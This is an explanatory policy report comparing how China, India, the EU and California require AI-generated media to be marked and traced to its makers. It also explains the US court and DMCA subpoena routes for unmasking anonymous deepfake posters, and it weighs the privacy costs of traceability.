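OnlyFake's customers benefited from a weak check, in which a bank accepts an uploaded picture of a document. Anthropic's rules seem designed to prevent this, since users must have the physical document in hand and may need to take a selfie. That makes cheating harder but not impossible. The Hong Kong gang with the stolen identity cards used deepfakes to get past face checks.

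A stolen identity document is worse for investigators than an invented one. Police soon find out that an invented name belongs to nobody and look for other evidence, but a stolen name may lead them to search the home of a real person, whose denial will be harder to believe because the service "verified" the account. Police who receive a verified name should check whether the account's logins and payments fit that person, and whether the selfie, if the service kept it, shows the same face.

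## Record-keeping and disclosure laws in China, India, the EU and the United States

A company that voluntarily checks passports or keeps prompts can stop at any time. Laws in China, India, the EU and California now impose some requirements, mainly that generation services mark their files. Each law's usefulness for tracing a deepfake depends mainly on whether the mark can lead to a person.

A mark can lead police to the maker of a deepfake only if it identifies the individual file, the service has a record of which account made that file, and the account belongs to someone the police can find.

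| | China | India | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in the file | The service's name or code, and a number for the content | A unique identifier, and information about the system that made the file | Signed metadata and a watermark, under a voluntary code | A unique identifier, the system's name and version, and the date |
| Must the service verify who its users are? | Yes | No | No | No |
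| Must it keep logs? | Yes | It must preserve evidence when it suspends an account | No | No |
| Who can get the user's name under these rules | The authorities | The victim, "in accordance with applicable law" | Nobody | Nobody |

Where the last row says "nobody", police can still use ordinary legal process, including the EU's new cross-border orders.

### China: a number in the file and a real name on the account

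China regulates synthetic media under the name "deep synthesis". The central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in force since January 2023, require services to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number or identity card number, and to prevent unverified users from publishing. Services must also store logs and give regulators and police data and technical help during inspections.

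Since September 2025, the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) have required each AI-generated file's metadata to contain the service's name or code and a reference number for the content. A mandatory national standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, has fields for whether AI made the content, which service made it, which platform spread it, and the number each company gave it, but no field for the user.

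The user's name does not need to be in the file, because police can get it in three steps:

1. They read the service's code and the content number from the metadata.
2. They ask the service which account made the content with that number.
3. The service looks up the phone or identity card number that the account holder verified.

Neither set of rules expressly requires a table matching content numbers to accounts, but the numbers would be of little use in tracing without one. China's Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

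The labelling measures also let a service provide a file without the visible "AI" label if a user asks for one, though the hidden label stays in the metadata. The service must first remind the user of their duties, and must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Someone who asks for such a file to make a fake look genuine therefore leaves a record of the request.

The metadata is the weak point because a screenshot does not copy it. China encourages watermarks but does not require them. Yu Yonghe, a senior official at the internet regulator, explained in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* that many small platforms lack the technical capacity for them.

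To save platforms money, the metadata also names only the latest platform to spread the file. Suppose a man posts a fake on the video site Bilibili, and a stranger downloads it and reposts it on the social network Weibo. The platform fields in the reposted file point to the stranger's Weibo post, and only the generation service's code and number still lead to the man who made the fake.

Metadata are also easy to forge. The standard includes an optional field for data that protect the label against tampering. If a service leaves it empty, someone could frame another user by copying the code and number from that user's file into a fake, which takes far less skill than forging a watermark.

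*China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, found tools for removing AI-content labels on sale for as little as 9.9 yuan (about $1.40), and custom services costing thousands. Sellers clean the metadata, convert the file several times and repost it across platforms.

In an early arrest after the 2023 rules took effect, Chinese police traced the suspect through the publication record and did not need a mark. In April 2023, police in Gansu province found an invented story about a train crash that killed nine people, posted by more than 20 accounts on a blogging platform run by the search company Baidu. The story was text, not a deepfake. The South China Morning Post reported that police traced it to a company owned by a man surnamed Hong and searched his home and computer. Hong had allegedly used ChatGPT to produce different versions of the story,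 which got past the platform's check for duplicates. Police could hardly have relied on OpenAI's records, because the company does not offer ChatGPT in China.

### India: disclosing the user's name to the victim

India's information technology ministry amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026. The amendment covers images, audio and video made or altered by computer so that they pass for real.

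Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update* (2026), a law firm's summary that reprints the main changes, describes the required mark as permanent metadata or something equivalent, where technically feasible. The mark must include a unique identifier and identify the company's "computer resource" that made the file. Earlier ministry guidance went further, calling for identifiers that could reveal "the creator or first originator" of a deepfake, according to SCC Online, a legal publisher.

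The amended rules deal with the user's identity separately. Under rule 3(1)(ca), a company that offers tools for making or spreading synthetic media must warn users of the possible consequences of breaking the rules, including "identification of such user and disclosure of the identity of the violating user" to a complainant who is the victim or acting for them. The next clause requires a company that learns of a violation to take "expeditious and appropriate action", and refers back to the same list of consequences.

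The rule requires disclosure to be "in accordance with applicable law" but does not specify a court order, police request or any other legal process. A platform could read this as permission to give a victim the name whenever no other law forbids it, or as applying only when another law already requires disclosure.

The government's public information portal, Vikaspedia, supports the narrower reading. It describes disclosure as happening where the law requires it and with due process. If that is right, the clause adds little for victims, who could already go to court. The Delhi High Court has ordered platforms to hand over subscriber details in suits that film stars brought over AI fakes of themselves.

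On the broader reading, a platform's complaints staff would decide who counts as a victim. A man trying to find his former wife, who posts under a false name, could complain that a video on her account is a deepfake of him. The platform could restore the video if it removed it by mistake, but it could not undo telling him her name. The amendment gives platforms two hours, down from 24, to act on complaints about intimate or impersonating images. That deadline covers removal, not disclosure, but staff working that fast are badly placed to judge a contested claim.

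Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas objects that the amendment pushes platforms into deciding what is legal, which earlier Indian case law had kept them from doing. The Global Network Initiative responded to a second amendment, proposed later in 2026, in its *Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines*. It warns that such measures could undermine trust in digital services unless they come with legal safeguards.

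A less noticed part of the rules, which may help investigators more, requires platforms to suspend accounts for unlawful synthetic media "without vitiating the evidence". Vikaspedia explains this as keeping logs and other relevant information. Victims elsewhere often lose those records while they wait for police to send a preservation request. There appears to be no public case of an Indian platform giving a victim a user's name under the new clause.

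### The EU: marks that identify the company

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI companies to ensure that their systems' outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. The duty is meant to help people recognise synthetic media and does not cover identifying who made a particular file.

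Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, set out how a company can comply. Signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, and a company that does not sign must still obey Article 50. For images, audio and video, signatories normally apply two marks:

- **Signed metadata.** These record that AI made or altered the file, with a digital signature and a time stamp. The code encourages companies to add their own name, the system's name and the type of edit.
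- **An invisible watermark.** This is meant to survive when someone strips the metadata.

The signature makes the Chinese kind of forgery much harder, because altering signed metadata breaks the signature. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, believes only one existing technology, C2PA, meets the code's description of signed metadata. OpenAI already uses C2PA for its images.

The code steers companies away from identifying users. It encourages them to add richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If personal details are strictly necessary, or the user asks for them, the code recommends keeping them in a separate part of the metadata. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, had complained in its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026) that the draft's metadata measure had no privacy protection. It wanted companies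 to leave out personal information by default and to record the tools and edits in every case. The final code partly meets the first request but leaves most recording of tools and edits optional.

Another provision discourages user-level watermarks, perhaps by accident. Signatories must offer the public a free tool that reads their marks, and the tool must show any additional information a watermark contains. Taken literally, this means a company that hid account numbers in its pictures would have to show them to anyone who used the tool. But the code also encourages companies to show different amounts of detail to different audiences, so a company might be able to reserve the number for the police.

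The code makes logging optional. Its first draft required logging "where necessary", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). In the final version, companies that log to help recognise their own content may log only outputs, and must let users control what is logged and for how long. A deepfake maker could presumably use that control to have the log deleted. Under the code, none of this creates "a general commitment to log, monitor, or retain prompts". Companies may still hold account records for other reasons, such as billing and security.

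The time stamp can partly make up for the missing identifier. Suppose a hypothetical service makes 10 million pictures a day and its time stamps are accurate to the second. The stamp would narrow the search to about 116 pictures, which an employee could look through in a few minutes. But if the service has kept neither its outputs nor the times at which each account used it, the stamp can't help identify the account.

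Under the code, police get free and unlimited use of signatories' checking tools. They can download a signed result that includes a digital fingerprint of the file they submitted, which could help prove in court which file they tested. By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their watermark checkers work together, for example through a shared tool or a public marker in the file that shows which checker to use. Investigators would then no longer have to try each company's tool in turn.

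Under the code, detectors that work without a mark are optional, on the grounds that the technology was not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements.

WITNESS's other main objection concerned open-weight models, because private individuals who run them at home have no duty to mark what they generate. WITNESS wanted developers to build a mark into the model during training, people who adapt a model to preserve the mark where feasible, and sites that distribute models to make sure they carry one. The final code only encourages developers to build watermarks into their models. A determined user might be able to remove a built-in mark by retraining the model, but many casual users would not bother.

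By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code for AI companies, according to the European Commission (2026). They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Neither xAI, Grok's developer, nor ElevenLabs, whose software made the fake Biden robocall, was on the list.

### California: an identifier that the public may not see

No US federal law requires generation services in general to mark their files. California's AI Transparency Act, in operation since 2 August 2026, covers services with more than a million monthly users that are available in the state. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), each image, video or audio file must carry a hidden disclosure that uniquely identifies it and gives the system's name and version and the date. Companies must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free tool for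 checking files.

California law protects the privacy of both the people who use an AI detection tool and the people who made the files they check. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.2*, as published by Public.law, the tool must show "system provenance data", such as which service made the file, but not "personal provenance data". According to FindLaw's *California Code, Business and Professions Code*, the company may not keep any personal provenance data from submitted files. It also may not collect personal information from the people who submit them, except contact details from those who send feedback and agree to be contacted.

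It is less clear whether the tool may show the unique identifier. LegalFina's *Section § 22757* quotes the definition of system provenance data as data "not reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user". The identifier is meaningless to a stranger, but a company that records which account made which file can use it to identify the user. If the tool may show the identifier, a victim could copy it into a police report, and the company could look up one record instead of searching millions of pictures. Otherwise, police would have to send the company the picture.

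The Act does not require the company to keep such a table or to know who its users are. California's design falls just short of China's because every file carries an identifier, but nothing guarantees that anyone can look it up.

From January 2027, websites that distribute AI systems may not knowingly offer any that lack the hidden disclosure. This could affect some open-weight models of the kind that worried WITNESS, but it would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

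State authorities can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one that lasted 30 days could cost $150,000. Victims cannot sue under the Act. In August the state legislature was considering SB 1000, which would extend the Act to services with fewer than a million users and change the checking tool.

### How a US plaintiff unmasks an anonymous poster

Victims can bring other claims, such as defamation, and use the lawsuit to find out who posted a fake. A plaintiff who does not know the name sues "John Doe" and tries to subpoena the website. In federal court, the two sides normally have to confer before either can demand evidence. They can't do that when the defendant is unknown, so the plaintiff asks the judge for an exception. *Strike 3 Holdings, LLC v. Doe* (2025), from the US District Court for the Western District of New York, lists the factors a judge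 considers when a plaintiff wants a subscriber's name from an internet provider. They include evidence of a valid claim, a specific request and the lack of any other way to get the information.

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so many courts require more when the defendant's only alleged wrong is something he said. The two best-known tests come from state courts. In *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), a software company wanted the name of someone who had criticised it on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court set out these steps:

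1. The plaintiff tries to notify the anonymous poster, for example on the same message board, and allows time to respond.
2. The plaintiff identifies the exact statements at issue.
3. The plaintiff produces enough evidence to support each part of the claim.
4. The judge weighs the poster's right to anonymity against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

Dendrite lost because it could not show that the posts had harmed it.

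In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Cahill, a town councilman, sued over anonymous posts that called him paranoid. The Delaware Supreme Court kept the notice requirement and required enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, the stage at which a judge dismisses claims that no jury could accept. It dropped the separate weighing step and did not require plaintiffs to prove things they could not know without the poster's name, such as whether the poster knew the statement was false. Cahill still lost because the court thought no reasonable reader would read the posts as statements of fact.

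Most victims of sexual or defamatory deepfakes should be able to pass either test. The nurse in the invented case could swear that she never collapsed beside a medicine cabinet and show the judge the staff portrait the faker used. A mayor who sued over an AI video of himself doing something plainly impossible would fail, as Cahill did, because nobody would believe the video.

Meeting these tests takes time, however. The plaintiff must hire a lawyer, go before a judge and wait through a notice period, and a generation service may delete its records within 30 days. Even a successful plaintiff may get only a name and an address. The Stored Communications Act generally stops the companies it covers from giving message contents to private litigants, so the plaintiff may not get the prompts unless more courts decide, as the California judge in the ChatGPT case did, that the Act has not been shown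 to apply.

### Subpoenas without a judge

Copyright owners have a faster route under section 512(h) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), quoted by Proskauer. They can ask a court clerk for a subpoena that orders an online service to identify an alleged infringer, without first filing a lawsuit. No judge reviews the request unless somebody objects.

A deepfake victim can sometimes use this subpoena. If someone turned a woman's selfie into a fake nude, she normally owns the copyright in the selfie, so she could send the website a takedown notice and then request the subpoena. She must swear that she will use the name she obtains only to protect her copyright. If a friend or a school photographer took the picture, she has no copyright to rely on.

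People have also used these subpoenas against critics. In 2022, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on one such case, *In re DMCA § 512(h) Subpoena to Twitter, Inc*. An anonymous account had criticised Brian Sheth, a private equity billionaire, in six tweets with photographs. Within weeks, a company that the judge called "mysterious" registered copyrights in the photographs and subpoenaed Twitter for the user's identity. Twitter fought the subpoena, and the judge cancelled it.

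*In re DMCA Subpoena to Reddit, Inc* (2020), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, concerned an attempt by Watch Tower, which represents Jehovah's Witnesses, to learn the name of a Reddit user who had posted its documents to criticise it. The first judge would have let only Watch Tower's lawyers learn the name. According to the legal database Midpage, a second judge found that the posts were fair use, and therefore not infringement, and cancelled the subpoena.

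Both critics kept their anonymity, but only because someone paid lawyers to defend it for more than a year. Objections can also fail. TorrentFreak, a site that covers copyright disputes, reported in December 2025 that a judge had ordered the web address registrar GoDaddy to identify the owners of more than 100 addresses accused of infringement, despite one owner's objection.

The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in April 2025, would create a federal right to control realistic digital copies of one's voice and likeness. It includes a similar clerk-issued subpoena for identifying people accused of violating that right. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

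The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that also defended the Reddit user, objects that the bill would let people unmask a critic without a judge's approval or any proof. More people could misuse the bill than can misuse copyright law, because they would not need to own a relevant photograph, only to claim that a video faked their likeness. A politician could claim that an unflattering genuine video was a deepfake and get the name of whoever posted it. The bill makes exceptions for news, commentary and satire, but the clerk handling the request would not decide whether they apply.

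Supporters can fairly reply that the records may be gone if a victim has to wait months for a judge. Congress could let a clerk order a service to preserve its records at once, and leave a judge to decide whether the victim gets the name. Police already send preservation requests first and seek subpoenas or warrants later.

### What traceability costs lawful users, and the evidence that it works

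China's system gives investigators the most information, but it also places the greatest burden on lawful users. The 2023 rules that require real names also forbid content that would "harm the image of the nation". The system keeps the same records on a satirist who makes a cartoon video of an official as on a man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour.

In Europe and California, the satirist's file identifies only the service, so the authorities need separate legal process to identify the satirist. The same limit also protects the neighbour's tormentor if the service has deleted its logs by the time police request them.

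It is too early to judge enforcement in most of these places. The EU's duty has covered older systems for only three days, and no penalty under California's Act appears to be public.

China's published figures are mostly about labelling. Yu wrote in February 2026 that major services had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content since September and provided users with more than 1 billion files containing labels. The number of files matters more for tracing, because metadata travel only with a file. Neither figure measures how often a label helped identify someone.

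Xinhua gives the only figure on tracing itself. Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University told the agency that hidden labels cut the time needed to trace responsibility in one cross-border investigation of AI-made fake news from an average of 72 hours to 12. They said the labels quickly show which tool made a file and which platforms spread it. Xinhua does not name the case or say whether investigators identified the person responsible.
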